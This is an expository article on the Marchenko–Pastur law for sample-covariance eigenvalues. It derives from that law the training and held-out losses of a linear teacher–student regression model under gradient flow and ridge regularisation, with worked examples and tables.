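# How the Marchenko–Pastur eigenvalue distribution sets training and held-out loss in linear models of learning

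## What is the model, and what does the Marchenko–Pastur law say?

The Marchenko–Pastur law is a theorem of random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large matrices with random entries. It describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from a limited number of samples of many independent variables. Statisticians use it as a baseline for how much these eigenvalues spread out by chance alone. Machine learning theorists also use it, because the eigenvalues determine how fast a linear model learns by gradient descent, how much of the noise in its training data it fits, and how much worse it does on new data than on the training data.

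Neural networks are not linear, but linear models are worth studying because they can be solved. In *A Toy Model*, the opening chapter of his course notes on neural-network training dynamics, Grosse recommends asking whether any given neural-network phenomenon also happens in linear regression. There, linear algebra is often enough to work out how fast gradient descent converges, what it converges to and how well the result generalises.

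### The teacher and the student

Linear regression predicts a number y, the label, from a list of d numbers, the input x. The prediction is w·x: multiply each input coordinate by a weight and add up. Learning means choosing the weights w. To measure exactly how well a learner does, theorists generate the labels themselves, from a fixed rule of the same form plus some noise:

y = w\*·x + ε

The fixed rule w\* is the teacher, and the model that estimates it is the student. The label noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². The coordinates of x are independent, each with mean zero and variance one; they may be Gaussian, or +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student is fit to n examples, without access to w\*.

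The model's behavior depends heavily on the aspect ratio γ = d/n, the number of input dimensions per training sample. Many data sets have too few observations per variable to fit the small γ that classical statistics assumed. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, gives the example of 162 recordings of one speech sound, each a spectrum measured at 256 points, so γ is about 1.6.

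Two losses measure the student. The training loss is its mean squared error on the n examples it has:

training loss = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)²

The held-out loss is its expected squared error on a fresh example from the same source, label noise included. On such an example the error is (w\* − w)·x + ε. Squaring this and averaging removes all the cross terms, since the coordinates and the noise are independent with mean zero, and what remains is

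held-out loss = |w − w\*|² + σ²

The excess loss, meaning the held-out loss minus σ², is the squared distance between student and teacher, so no student can have a held-out loss below σ².

The signal strength, r², is the squared length of w\*. With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2, a student whose weights are all zero has a held-out loss of 1.2, and a perfect copy of the teacher has a loss of 0.2. These values give a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, which Advani and Saxe use in their simulations in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017). They also draw the teacher's weights at random, so that on average every direction carries an equal share of the signal. Bordelon and Pehlevan still use this set-up as their basic learning problem in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (2026), before moving on to random features and deep linear networks.

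### The training loss as a bowl

Stack the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X. The sample covariance matrix is S = XᵀX/n, a d-by-d table whose entry in row j and column k is the training-set average of the product xⱼxₖ. Substituting the teacher's rule into the training loss, with ε now standing for the list of n noise values, gives

training loss = (w − w\*)ᵀ S (w − w\*) − 2 (w − w\*)·(Xᵀε/n) + |ε|²/n

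The expression is quadratic in w, and S alone determines its shape. An eigenvector of S is a direction v that S scales without turning, so Sv = sv, where the number s is the eigenvalue. Because S is a symmetric d-by-d matrix, it has d such directions at right angles to each other. If v has length one, s is the average of (v·xᵢ)² over the training set. This is the mean squared component of the training inputs along v, so s is never negative.

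With two weights, the training loss can be drawn as a surface whose height above each point (w₁, w₂) is the loss at those weights. The surface is a bowl, and its horizontal slices are ellipses with axes along the two eigenvectors. Starting from the bottom, a step of length a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s raises the loss by sa². If the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.1, a unit step raises the loss by 2 along one eigenvector and 0.1 along the other, so the bowl looks more like a trough. The curvature (the second derivative) along an eigenvector is 2s. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla's *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces* puts a factor of one half in front of the loss, which makes the curvatures equal to the eigenvalues. With that factor, gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, shrinks the error along an eigenvector as exp(−st), so the error shrinks faster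 in steeper directions.

The held-out loss is also a bowl, but it is round and its bottom is at w\*. Its formula has the true covariance matrix of the inputs in place of S, and for independent unit-variance inputs that matrix is the identity, with every eigenvalue equal to 1. The student descends the training bowl, which is elliptical and has its bottom shifted away from w\* by label noise.

### Why the sample covariance is not the identity

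In a small example, each input has two coordinates, each set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin flip, and there are two training samples. Half the time, the second sample equals the first or its negative. The eigenvalues of S are then 2 and 0, so the bowl is curved in one direction and flat in the other. The other half of the time, the two samples are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1, and the bowl is round. With n samples, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c, where c is the average of n random signs. A typical c has size 0.1 when n = 100 and 0.01 when n = 10,000.

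More samples therefore solve the problem if d stays fixed. *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) treats this as the case γ = 0 and notes that the largest and smallest eigenvalues both converge to 1.

Adding samples does not bring the eigenvalues of S close to 1 if d grows along with n, even though each entry of S still becomes accurate. An off-diagonal entry averages n products with mean zero and variance one, so its typical size is 1/√n. For d = n = 1000 that is about 0.03, so S looks close to the identity entry by entry. But S has a million entries, and their errors add up. The sum of the squared distances of the eigenvalues from 1 equals the sum of the squared entries of S minus the identity, which is roughly d² × 1/n. Dividing by the d eigenvalues gives a mean squared distance of d/n = γ. A typical eigenvalue is therefore about √γ away from its correct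 value of 1, and at γ = 1 this error is as large as the correct value.

In an example from Johnstone, all ten population eigenvalues were equal, but the sample eigenvalues from a single random 10-by-10 Gaussian data matrix ranged from 0.003 to 3.07, a factor of about 1000.

### The law

The eigenvalues fail to gather at 1, but they do settle into a fixed pattern. Let d and n both go to infinity while γ stays constant, which is the proportional limit. S itself has no limit there, since its size keeps changing, yet the histogram of its eigenvalues loses its randomness and converges to a definite curve, as *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) explains for Gaussian inputs. That curve is the Marchenko–Pastur law. Between two edges

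s₋ = (1 − √γ)² and s₊ = (1 + √γ)²

it has the density

ρ(s) = √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋)) / (2πγs)

and outside them the density is zero. If γ exceeds 1, there is in addition a point mass of 1 − 1/γ at s = 0: that fraction of all the eigenvalues is exactly zero. The area under ρ between two values is the share of eigenvalues that fall between them. The mean of the whole distribution is 1 and its variance is γ, in agreement with the count of errors above. If the inputs have variance v in place of 1, every eigenvalue scales by v, a form that *Quantifying the failure of symmetry learning in linear diffusion models* (2026) sets out with the same γ.

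The law depends on the inputs only through their independence and variance. Gaussian inputs and coin flips therefore have the same limiting spectrum, and matrices of moderate size already come close to it. Le Cun and colleagues compared the formula with histograms from 200-dimensional ±1 inputs and found the effects of finite size negligible. A histogram can't rule out a few stray eigenvalues beyond the edges, since a handful among thousands barely changes it. Johnstone cites a 1980 result of Geman that the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge, s₊. Johnstone worked out the scatter around that edge, which shrinks like d to the power −2/3.

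Marcenko and Pastur (1967), in *Distribution of Eigenvalues for Some Sets of Random Matrices*, trace their problem and method to work by Dyson and Lifshitz on the energy levels of disordered materials. They proved a more general theorem by following how the spectrum shifts as random terms are added to the matrix one at a time. The formula above is their first worked example. According to Johnstone, Stein reached the result independently in 1969 and many others rediscovered it. Researchers began using the law to study learning around 1990. Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used it to follow a linear student's error through training, taking the density from a 1989 paper they wrote with Thorbergsson. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, used it to calculate learning times. The law now appears in textbooks such as *Mathematics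 of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026), which covers it in the chapter on principal component analysis.

These works use different conventions. Most of the learning papers use α = n/d, which is 1/γ, while Johnstone uses γ for n/d. Advani and Saxe, and Krogh and Hertz, also divide the matrix by d instead of the n used in S, so s is γ times their eigenvalue. The density that Bordelon and Pehlevan print lacks the factor 1/γ in its continuous part and so does not integrate to the right total, although the expression they derive it from includes the factor.

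### Three shapes

The ratios γ = 1/2, 1 and 2 produce three quite different spectra. The sample sizes in the table are for d = 1000.

| γ | Samples n | Eigenvalues equal to zero | Range of the others | Largest over smallest nonzero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2000 | none | 0.086 to 2.91 | 34 |
| 1 | 1000 | none | 0 to 4 | no upper limit |
| 2 | 500 | half | 0.17 to 5.83 | 34 |

With two samples per dimension (γ = 1/2), √γ is 0.707 and the edges are 0.293² = 0.086 and 1.707² = 2.91. The density climbs steeply from the lower edge to a peak of 0.90 at s = 1/6, falls to 0.42 by s = 1, and trails off towards 2.91. Even with twice as many samples as dimensions, the training loss curves 34 times as sharply in some directions as in others, while the held-out loss curves equally in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue is still clearly above zero.

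At γ = 1 that space closes, because the lower edge is (1 − 1)² = 0. The upper edge is 4, and the density simplifies to √((4 − s)/s)/(2π), which goes to infinity at zero like 1/(π√s). Integrating the density shows that a share of about (2/π)√s of the eigenvalues lies below any small value s, so about 6 per cent are below 0.01 and 0.6 per cent are below 0.0001. Setting that share equal to one eigenvalue in d gives a rough size for the smallest, 2.5/d², which is a few millionths for d = 1000. None of these eigenvalues is exactly zero, so the training data constrain the student in every direction, but only very weakly in some. These nearly flat directions raise the held-out loss the most when the labels are noisy.

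With half a sample per dimension (γ = 2), the gap above zero opens again. Half of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the rest lie between 0.414² = 0.17 and 2.414² = 5.83. Since the overall mean must still be 1, the nonzero eigenvalues average 2. They follow the γ = 1/2 spectrum stretched by a factor of two, because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. Swapping samples and dimensions therefore turns γ into 1/γ and changes only the scale of the nonzero eigenvalues.

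### Counting the zero eigenvalues

The point mass at zero requires no limit theorem, only a count of dimensions. Written out sample by sample, the matrix acts on a direction v as

Sv = (1/n) Σ (v·xᵢ) xᵢ

If v is perpendicular to every training input, each term in Sv is zero, so Sv = 0. Conversely, if Sv = 0, then the average of (v·xᵢ)² is zero, so every v·xᵢ must be zero. The null directions, those with eigenvalue zero, are therefore exactly the directions perpendicular to all n training inputs. When n is smaller than d, the inputs span an n-dimensional subspace (Gaussian inputs are linearly independent with probability one), which leaves d − n independent perpendicular directions. As a fraction of d, this is 1 − n/d = 1 − 1/γ, the weight at zero in the law. With 1000 dimensions and 500 samples, exactly 500 eigenvalues are zero.

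The training loss is flat along a null direction, so gradient descent doesn't change the component of the student's weights in that direction. Krogh and Hertz explained the spike at zero this way, and Advani and Saxe call the set of such directions the frozen subspace. The smallest case has two weights and one training input, (1, 1), so the student's prediction on that input depends only on w₁ + w₂. If the student's weights match the teacher's and we then add 5 to one and subtract 5 from the other, the training loss stays the same but the held-out loss rises by 50.

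## Why do random inputs produce this spectrum?

Counting dimensions explains the zero eigenvalues but not how the others spread between s₋ and s₊. Individual eigenvalues are hard to calculate because each one depends on every entry of S. Averages over all the eigenvalues are much easier to calculate, and one family of these averages determines the whole spectrum.

### The Stieltjes transform

For any positive number λ, let

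m(−λ) = the average of 1/(s + λ) over the spectrum

This function is m(−λ), where m is the Stieltjes transform of the spectrum. It equals the trace of (S + λI)⁻¹ divided by d, where I is the identity matrix, so we can work with it without finding the eigenvalues. The minus sign appears because the transform at a general point z is the average of 1/(s − z) over the eigenvalues s.

The symbol λ also stands for the ridge penalty, which adds λ|w|² to the training loss to discourage large weights. The best weights for a list of labels y are then (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy/n, so every eigenvalue s in the inverse becomes s + λ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, the student misses a fraction λ/(s + λ) of the teacher's weight, and label noise adds an error with variance σ²s/(n(s + λ)²). The held-out loss sums the squares of these errors over all eigenvectors, so it depends on the averages of λ²/(s + λ)²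 and s/(s + λ)². These averages equal λ²m′ and m − λm′, where m′ is the derivative of the transform, or the average of 1/(s + λ)². *A Universal Trade-off Between the Model Size, Test Loss, and Training Loss* (Ghosh and Belkin, 2022) uses this form for its loss formulas. The training loss also depends on the spectrum only through m and m′.

The transform also describes training by gradient flow. Without a penalty, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s decays as exp(−st), and integrating exp(−st)·exp(−λt) over all times t gives 1/(s + λ). So m is the Laplace transform of the average of exp(−st) over the eigenvalues, and either function determines the other.

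### Adding one sample

Write G for (S + λI)⁻¹. Since (S + λI)G is the identity, taking its trace and dividing by d gives

1 = λm + tr(SG)/d

S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the samples, so tr(SG) is the average of the numbers xᵢᵀGxᵢ. These would be easy to estimate if G did not itself depend on xᵢ. To separate the two, let G₋ᵢ be the same inverse with the term for sample i left out of S. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which shows how an inverse changes when one such term enters the matrix, gives

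xᵢᵀGxᵢ = q/(1 + q/n), with q = xᵢᵀG₋ᵢxᵢ

Now xᵢ is independent of the matrix in the middle. Its coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, so the expected value of q is the trace of G₋ᵢ. One sample in n barely changes that trace, so it is close to dm. The random scatter of q is only of order √d, which is negligible next to dm when d is large. Hence q/n is close to γm for every sample, each xᵢᵀGxᵢ is close to dm/(1 + γm), and the trace equation becomes 1 = λm + m/(1 + γm). Solving for the m outside the fraction gives

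m = 1/(λ + 1/(1 + γm))

The equation is self-consistent, with m on both sides, because the sample we singled out is statistically the same as all the others. Statisticians call this derivation a leave-one-out argument, and physicists call it the cavity method. Yaskov (2015), in *A short proof of the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, makes it rigorous in a few pages by bounding the error in each approximation.

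We can explain the term 1/(1 + γm) by adding a feature (one more input coordinate) instead of a sample. If S were exactly the identity, m would be 1/(λ + 1), so random sampling replaces a curvature of 1 with the smaller value 1/(1 + γm). The training inputs have a mean square close to 1 along the new coordinate, but the existing d weights can partly reproduce that coordinate's values on the n training samples. The part they can reproduce does not help determine the new weight. Without a penalty and with d < n, the existing weights can reproduce any list of n numbers that lies in a particular d-dimensional subspace. A random list has a share d/n = γ of its squared length in that subspace, so the curvature left for the new weight is 1 − γ. At γ = 1/2, this is half of what it would be with unlimited data. A positive penalty limits how much the existing weights can reproduce, so more of the curvature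 remains, and its value is 1/(1 + γm).

Bordelon and Pehlevan apply both steps to the training dynamics. They add a feature and track how its weight changes the training errors, then add a sample and track how its error changes the weights. Each step gives one equation, and combining the two gives the equation above, with a frequency iω in place of λ.

### Solving for the density

Multiplying out gives a quadratic, γλm² + (1 − γ + λ)m − 1 = 0. Its only positive solution is

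m = [√((1 − γ + λ)² + 4γλ) − (1 − γ + λ)] / (2γλ)

At γ = 1/2 and λ = 1/2, this is √8 − 2 = 0.8284. Iterating the self-consistent equation converges to the same number. Starting from 0.667, the value when S is the identity, the iteration gives 0.800, 0.824 and 0.828. As a separate check, we can average 1/(s + 1/2) directly over the Marchenko–Pastur density from the previous section. We substitute s = 1.5 + √2·cos θ, so that s runs from one edge to the other as θ goes from 0 to π. The trapezoid rule with eleven equally spaced interior values of θ then gives 0.828.

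To get the density from m, evaluate the transform at z = s + iε, a point just above the real axis. The imaginary part of 1/(sᵢ − s − iε) is a narrow spike centred on the eigenvalue sᵢ, with width about ε and area π. The imaginary part of m, divided by π, is therefore a smoothed histogram of the eigenvalues, which sharpens as ε shrinks. In the formula for m, replacing λ by −s turns the expression under the square root into

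(1 − γ − s)² − 4γs = (s − s₋)(s − s₊)

This is negative exactly when s lies between the two edges, so m has an imaginary part only there. That part is √((s₊ − s)(s − s₋))/(2γs), and dividing it by π gives the density ρ(s). For γ above 1, m grows like (1 − 1/γ)/λ as λ goes to zero, because a share 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is exactly zero.

### Averages of 1/s and 1/s²

Without a penalty, the damage that label noise does depends on the average of 1/s. For γ below 1, setting λ = 0 in the self-consistent equation leaves m = 1 + γm, so

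average of 1/s = 1/(1 − γ)

Differentiating the quadratic with respect to λ and then setting λ = 0 gives

average of 1/s² = 1/(1 − γ)³

At γ = 1/2, the averages of 1/s and 1/s² are 2 and 8. At γ = 0.9, they are 10 and 1000, although the average eigenvalue is still 1. At γ = 1, the transform simplifies to m = (√(1 + 4/λ) − 1)/2, which grows like 1/√λ as λ goes to zero, so the average of 1/s is infinite.

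For γ above 1, the zero eigenvalues make the full averages infinite, and only the nonzero eigenvalues are of interest. These are γ times the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d, which follow the law with ratio 1/γ. Their reciprocals therefore average (1/γ) × 1/(1 − 1/γ) = 1/(γ − 1). Only a share 1/γ of all the eigenvalues is nonzero, so their contribution to the average over all d directions is

1/(γ(γ − 1))

The same steps give a contribution of 1/(γ − 1)³ to the average of 1/s². At γ = 2 the two contributions are 1/2 and 1. Ghosh and Belkin state the limits 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ)³ for every positive γ. However, the last step of each proof replaces √((1 − γ)²) with 1 − γ, which is correct only for γ below 1.

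### What the inputs must satisfy

The derivation used randomness only to replace xᵀAx by the trace of A, where A is a matrix independent of x. Yaskov's short proof requires only that the difference between the two, divided by d, go to zero for every sequence of matrices A with bounded spectral norm. Gaussian inputs satisfy this condition, and so do many others. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero and variance one, the off-diagonal entries of A contribute uncorrelated terms that largely cancel. The diagonal entries contribute a weighted sum of the xⱼ², which by the law of large numbers is close to the trace relative to d. For coin flips (xⱼ = ±1), every xⱼ² is exactly 1, so the diagonal part equals the trace.

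The tails of the distribution matter very little. Yaskov (2015), in *The necessary and sufficient conditions in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem*, proves an exact criterion for independent coordinates, which he credits to Girko. The law holds if and only if, for every positive ε, the share of the variance from values larger than ε√d vanishes as d grows. This is the Lindeberg condition from the central limit theorem. When all coordinates follow one fixed distribution, a finite variance is enough.

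The independence assumption can also be weakened, but it is not enough for the coordinates to be uncorrelated. Suppose each input has a single nonzero coordinate, at a random position, equal to √d or −√d. Apart from sign and scale, this is the one-hot encoding used for words and categories. The coordinates have mean zero, variance one and no correlation, yet S is diagonal, and each eigenvalue is γ times the number of samples whose nonzero coordinate is at the corresponding position. The spectrum has the same mean, 1, and variance, γ, as the Marchenko–Pastur law, but a different shape. At γ = 1/2, for example, about 13.5 per cent of the eigenvalues are zero because no sample is nonzero at those positions, whereas the Marchenko–Pastur law has no eigenvalues at zero.

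The law still holds under milder dependence. *Marchenko-Pastur law with relaxed independence conditions* (2019) proves it for inputs made of independent blocks, with dependence allowed inside each block, and for inputs whose coordinates are products of independent variables. Yaskov shows that the squared length of the input, divided by d, must converge to 1 for the law to hold, so it fails if some inputs are systematically longer than others. For correlated inputs, the spectrum follows a more general equation of the same kind that includes the true covariance matrix.

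Even if the histogram converges, the averages of 1/s may not, because a single eigenvalue very close to zero could dominate them. A positive penalty λ prevents this because 1/(s + λ) never exceeds 1/λ. Without a penalty, the smallest eigenvalue has to stay near the lower edge. According to *Phase transition for the smallest eigenvalue of high-dimensional sample correlation matrices* (2026), its convergence to that edge requires only a finite second moment, while the largest eigenvalue converges to the upper edge only if the fourth moment is finite, so heavy-tailed inputs can produce stray large eigenvalues but not stray small ones.

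### The teacher's direction

An average over the spectrum weights every eigenvector equally, but the part of the held-out loss that comes from the teacher weights each eigenvector v by (w\*·v)². With γ = 1/2 and λ = 1/2, 73 per cent of the teacher's squared length would remain unlearned if it lay along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and 2 per cent if it lay along the one with the largest. The formula λ²m′, which assumes equal weights, gives 21 per cent.

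For Gaussian inputs, the weights are equal on average because of symmetry. Applying the same rotation to every input does not change the distribution of the training set. It rotates the eigenvectors but keeps the eigenvalues the same, so the eigenvectors point in uniformly random directions, whatever the eigenvalues are. A teacher fixed before the inputs are drawn therefore has an expected squared component of r²/d along each eigenvector. Drawing the teacher in a random direction, as Advani and Saxe do, has the same effect for any inputs.

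Coin-flip inputs lack this symmetry because they lie on the corners of a cube, and most rotations move those corners. Even so, the eigenvectors of S behave as if they were random. *Convergence rates of eigenvector empirical spectral distribution* (2013) proves that if each eigenvalue is weighted by the squared overlap between its eigenvector and a fixed direction, the weighted spectrum approaches the same Marchenko–Pastur law. The proof assumes a finite tenth moment and γ below 1, and the expected distribution has an error of order 1/√n. *Convergence of eigenvector empirical spectral distribution of sample covariance matrices* (2017) improved this result and extended it to correlated inputs. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, accordingly find that for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the limiting loss depends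 on the teacher only through its length. When the inputs are correlated, the loss also depends on the teacher's direction.

### How accurate is the limit at finite size?

Mathematicians usually measure the error by the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the share of eigenvalues below the threshold and the share the law predicts. *The rate of convergence of spectra of sample covariance matrices* (Götze, 2007) proved a bound of order 1/√n. *On the Rate of Convergence to the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (Götze and Tikhomirov, 2011) reduced it to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs whose tails fall off fast enough. This bound holds with high probability for a single random matrix and leaves little room for improvement, because the share of eigenvalues below a threshold moves in steps of 1/d. For the distribution averaged over many matrices,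 *Rate of Convergence of the Expected Spectral Distribution Function* (Götze and Tikhomirov, 2014) removed the logarithms and assumed only bounded fourth moments and a cap on the largest entries. *On Convergence Rates of Spiked Eigenvalue Estimates* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond the proportional limit by allowing d/n to tend to zero or infinity.

These bounds cover only the eigenvalues, but the loss also depends on the teacher. Stark and Dörnemann (2026) treat both in *Quantitative Resolvent Calculus for Sample Covariance Matrices*, assuming little more than bounded fourth moments. The error in m is of order 1/n, but the corresponding average for a fixed teacher direction has an error of order 1/√n because it depends on how that direction overlaps with the eigenvectors. For the excess loss of a ridge student, the error is of order r²/√n + σ²/n. In the running example with 2000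 samples, the two terms are 0.022 and 0.0001, up to constants that the theorem does not specify, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the teacher's direction. The bound holds even at γ = 1, where an earlier bound by Hastie and colleagues does not apply, but it requires λ to stay a fixed distance above zero.

For Gaussian inputs without a penalty, there is an exact formula for the expected average of 1/s over the nonzero eigenvalues. With more dimensions than samples, the average is n/(d − n − 1), which follows from a result of Belkin, Hsu and Xu that Ghosh and Belkin quote. Exchanging samples and dimensions gives n/(n − d − 1) when samples outnumber dimensions by at least two, compared with n/(n − d) from the limit formula.

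| Dimensions d | Samples n | Exact expected average of 1/s | Limit 1/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.22 | 2 |
| 1000 | 2000 | 2.002 | 2 |
| 1000 | 1010 | 112 | 101 |

The exact value exceeds the limit by a fraction 1/(n − d − 1), so the limit's accuracy depends only on n − d. For example, the error is about 11 per cent for both 10 dimensions with 20 samples and 1000 dimensions with 1010 samples.

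## How do the eigenvalues set the two losses during training?

Gradient flow moves the student's weights straight down the slope of the training loss. With the factor of one half that makes the curvatures equal to the eigenvalues, the weights obey

dw/dt = S(w\* − w) + Xᵀε/n

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second is a constant push from the label noise. S mixes the weights, so in the original coordinates this is a system of d coupled equations. Along the eigenvectors of S, it separates into d independent equations, each with one unknown.

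### One direction at a time

Take an eigenvector v of length one with eigenvalue s above zero. Let a be the teacher's component along v, and let e be the component of the error w\* − w. The push along v is a weighted sum of the n noise values. Its variance is σ²s/n, because the squared length of Xv is ns, so we can write the push as z√(s/n), where z is a random number with mean zero and variance σ². The equation for the error is then

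de/dt = −se − z√(s/n)

and its solution from zero starting weights is

e(t) = a exp(−st) − (z/√(ns)) (1 − exp(−st))

The signal part, a exp(−st), starts at the teacher's full component and decays to zero. The noise part starts at zero and grows towards z/√(ns), which has variance σ²/(ns). Both parts change at rate s, so the student fits the noise along a direction as fast as it learns the signal there.

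A small eigenvalue s makes the final noise error large because, at a given distance from the teacher, the pull back towards it is proportional to s, while the push from the noise is proportional to √s. The two balance at a distance proportional to 1/√s, where the weight settles. For d = 1000, n = 2000 and σ² = 0.2, the final noise variance is 0.00003 at the upper edge of the spectrum (s = 2.91) and 0.0012 at the lower edge (s = 0.086). The noise variance at the lower edge is larger than the teacher's average squared component, which is r²/d = 0.001.

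The signal error falls to 1 per cent of its starting value at t = 4.6/s, which is 1.6 at the upper edge and 54 at the lower edge.

### The held-out loss

The excess loss is the squared length of the error, so we square e(t) and add up the d directions. The product of the signal and noise parts averages to zero, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the teacher. Each direction carries r²/d of the signal on average, and d noise terms of size σ²/(ns) add up to γσ² times the average of 1/s. In the proportional limit,

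excess loss = ∫ [r² exp(−2st) + γσ² (1 − exp(−st))²/s] ρ(s) ds

The integral is an average over the Marchenko–Pastur law, including the point mass at zero when γ exceeds 1. The first term is the signal the student has not yet learned, and the second is the noise it has fitted. In a null direction, where the eigenvalue is zero, the first term stays at r² throughout training and the second stays at zero.

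Advani and Saxe show that if training starts from random weights instead of zero, the only change is to add the squared length of the starting weights to r². The random starting weights are an additional source of error, and gradient flow never removes the part that lies in the null directions.

### The training loss

The training loss is the average of the n squared residuals, where the list of residuals is X(w\* − w) + ε. Each eigenvector v with a nonzero eigenvalue corresponds to one direction in the n-dimensional space of such lists, the direction of Xv. The residual along it is √(ns) e(t) + z. After substituting the solution for e(t), most of the noise cancels and what remains is

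(√(ns) a + z) exp(−st)

The labels contain a signal component √(ns) a and a noise component z, and the student fits their sum. Both fade from the residuals at the same rate. Squaring, averaging and adding up the directions gives

training loss = ∫ [r²s + γσ²] exp(−2st) ρ(s) ds + σ²(1 − γ)

where the integral runs over s above zero and the last term is present only when γ is below 1. Here r²s is the signal in the labels along a direction with eigenvalue s, and γσ² is the label noise that the student is able to fit. The last term is noise that it cannot fit. With fewer weights than samples, n − d directions in the space of residuals are out of reach of any weight vector, and the noise there, a share 1 − γ of the total, stays in the training loss permanently. With more weights than samples there are no such directions, so the training loss falls to zero.

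Noisier labels take only slightly longer to fit. Late in training, most of the remaining training loss comes from the slowest direction and decays exponentially, so the time to reach a given small training loss grows only logarithmically with the noise variance, as Advani and Saxe find. For γ = 2 and σ² = 0.2, the training loss reaches 0.0001 at about t = 11, and doubling the noise variance delays this to about t = 12.

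Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) derive the same pair of integrals differently in *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory*, by following one typical weight and one typical residual through training. Their proof covers any independent inputs whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, whereas Advani and Saxe assumed Gaussian inputs.

### One error, two weightings

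Both losses depend on the same error vector. Without label noise, the held-out loss is the sum of its squared components e², and the training loss is the sum of se². An error along a direction with eigenvalue s = 0.001 adds one thousandth as much to the training loss as to the held-out loss, because the training inputs have almost no component in that direction, while new inputs vary equally in all directions.

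The factor s also links the two losses through time. Differentiating exp(−2st) with respect to t brings down a factor −2s, which turns the unweighted average into the weighted one. Without noise, therefore,

d(excess loss)/dt = −2 × training loss

Bordelon and Pehlevan use this identity to show that, without noise, the held-out loss cannot rise, because a training loss is never negative. The identity can be derived without random matrix theory. For any data set and any teacher, the squared length of the error changes at the rate −2(w\* − w)ᵀS(w\* − w), which is −2 times the noise-free training loss. The identity requires S to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, and Bordelon and Pehlevan show that it can fail once the inputs pass through a random projection.

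Integrating over time shows that the total fall in the held-out loss is twice the area under the training curve. For γ below 1, the excess loss falls from r² to zero, so the area is r²/2 whatever the spectrum. For γ = 2, the area is r²/4 because half the signal lies in null directions.

The held-out loss can therefore keep improving after the training loss is close to zero. A direction with a small eigenvalue adds little to the training loss, but its contribution decays slowly. At γ = 1 without noise, the excess loss eventually falls like 1/√t, and by the identity it is then 4t times the training loss. At t = 16, the training loss is 0.0015 and the held-out loss is still 0.10.

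### When noise makes the held-out loss rise

With label noise, the absorbed noise adds a positive term to the rate of change. One direction contributes

2 exp(−2st) [γσ² (exp(st) − 1) − r²s]

to the rate at which the excess loss changes. At t = 0 the bracket is −r²s, so every direction with a nonzero eigenvalue begins by improving. The exponential in the bracket keeps growing, however, and the sign changes at

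t = (1/s) ln(1 + r²s/(γσ²))

After this time, the direction's contribution to held-out loss grows, because the error from fitting noise rises faster than the remaining signal error falls. Advani and Saxe derive this as the best time to stop training if one could stop each direction separately.

The smaller a direction's eigenvalue s, the later its turning time, when its contribution to the held-out loss stops falling and starts to rise. The turning time never exceeds r²/(γσ²), which is 10, 5 and 2.5 for the running example at γ = 1/2, 1 and 2. The held-out loss must reach its minimum between the turning times of the two edges of the spectrum, because the contributions of all directions with nonzero eigenvalues are falling before the first of these times and rising after the second.

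| γ | Turning time at the upper edge | Turning time at the lower edge | Minimum of the held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 0.35, near t = 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.57, near t = 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.83, near t = 1.4 |

So any amount of label noise eventually makes the held-out loss turn upwards if training starts from zero weights. With little noise, the rise comes late and may be too small to notice. Its size depends on the smallest nonzero eigenvalues. A direction ends up worse than it was before training if its eigenvalue s is below γσ²/r². At γ = 1 this threshold is 0.2, and 28 per cent of the eigenvalues are below it. At γ = 1/2 the threshold is 0.1, barely above the lower edge of 0.086, so almost no direction ends up worse.

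The training loss falls throughout training because every term in its integral decays. It falls whether the student is fitting signal or noise, so it doesn't show when the held-out loss starts to rise.

### The running example in numbers

The next table evaluates both formulas for r² = 1 and σ² = 0.2.

| γ | Loss | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 4 | t = 16 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Training | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
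| 1/2 | Held-out | 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Training | 1.20 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | Held-out | 1.20 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.73 | diverges |
| 2 | Training | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Held-out | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The final values come from the averages of 1/s in the previous section. At γ = 1/2, the absorbed noise is γσ²/(1 − γ) = 0.2, which raises the held-out loss to twice its smallest possible value. At γ = 2, the absorbed noise is also 0.2. The other 0.5 of the excess is signal in the null directions, which makes the held-out loss level off at a high value.

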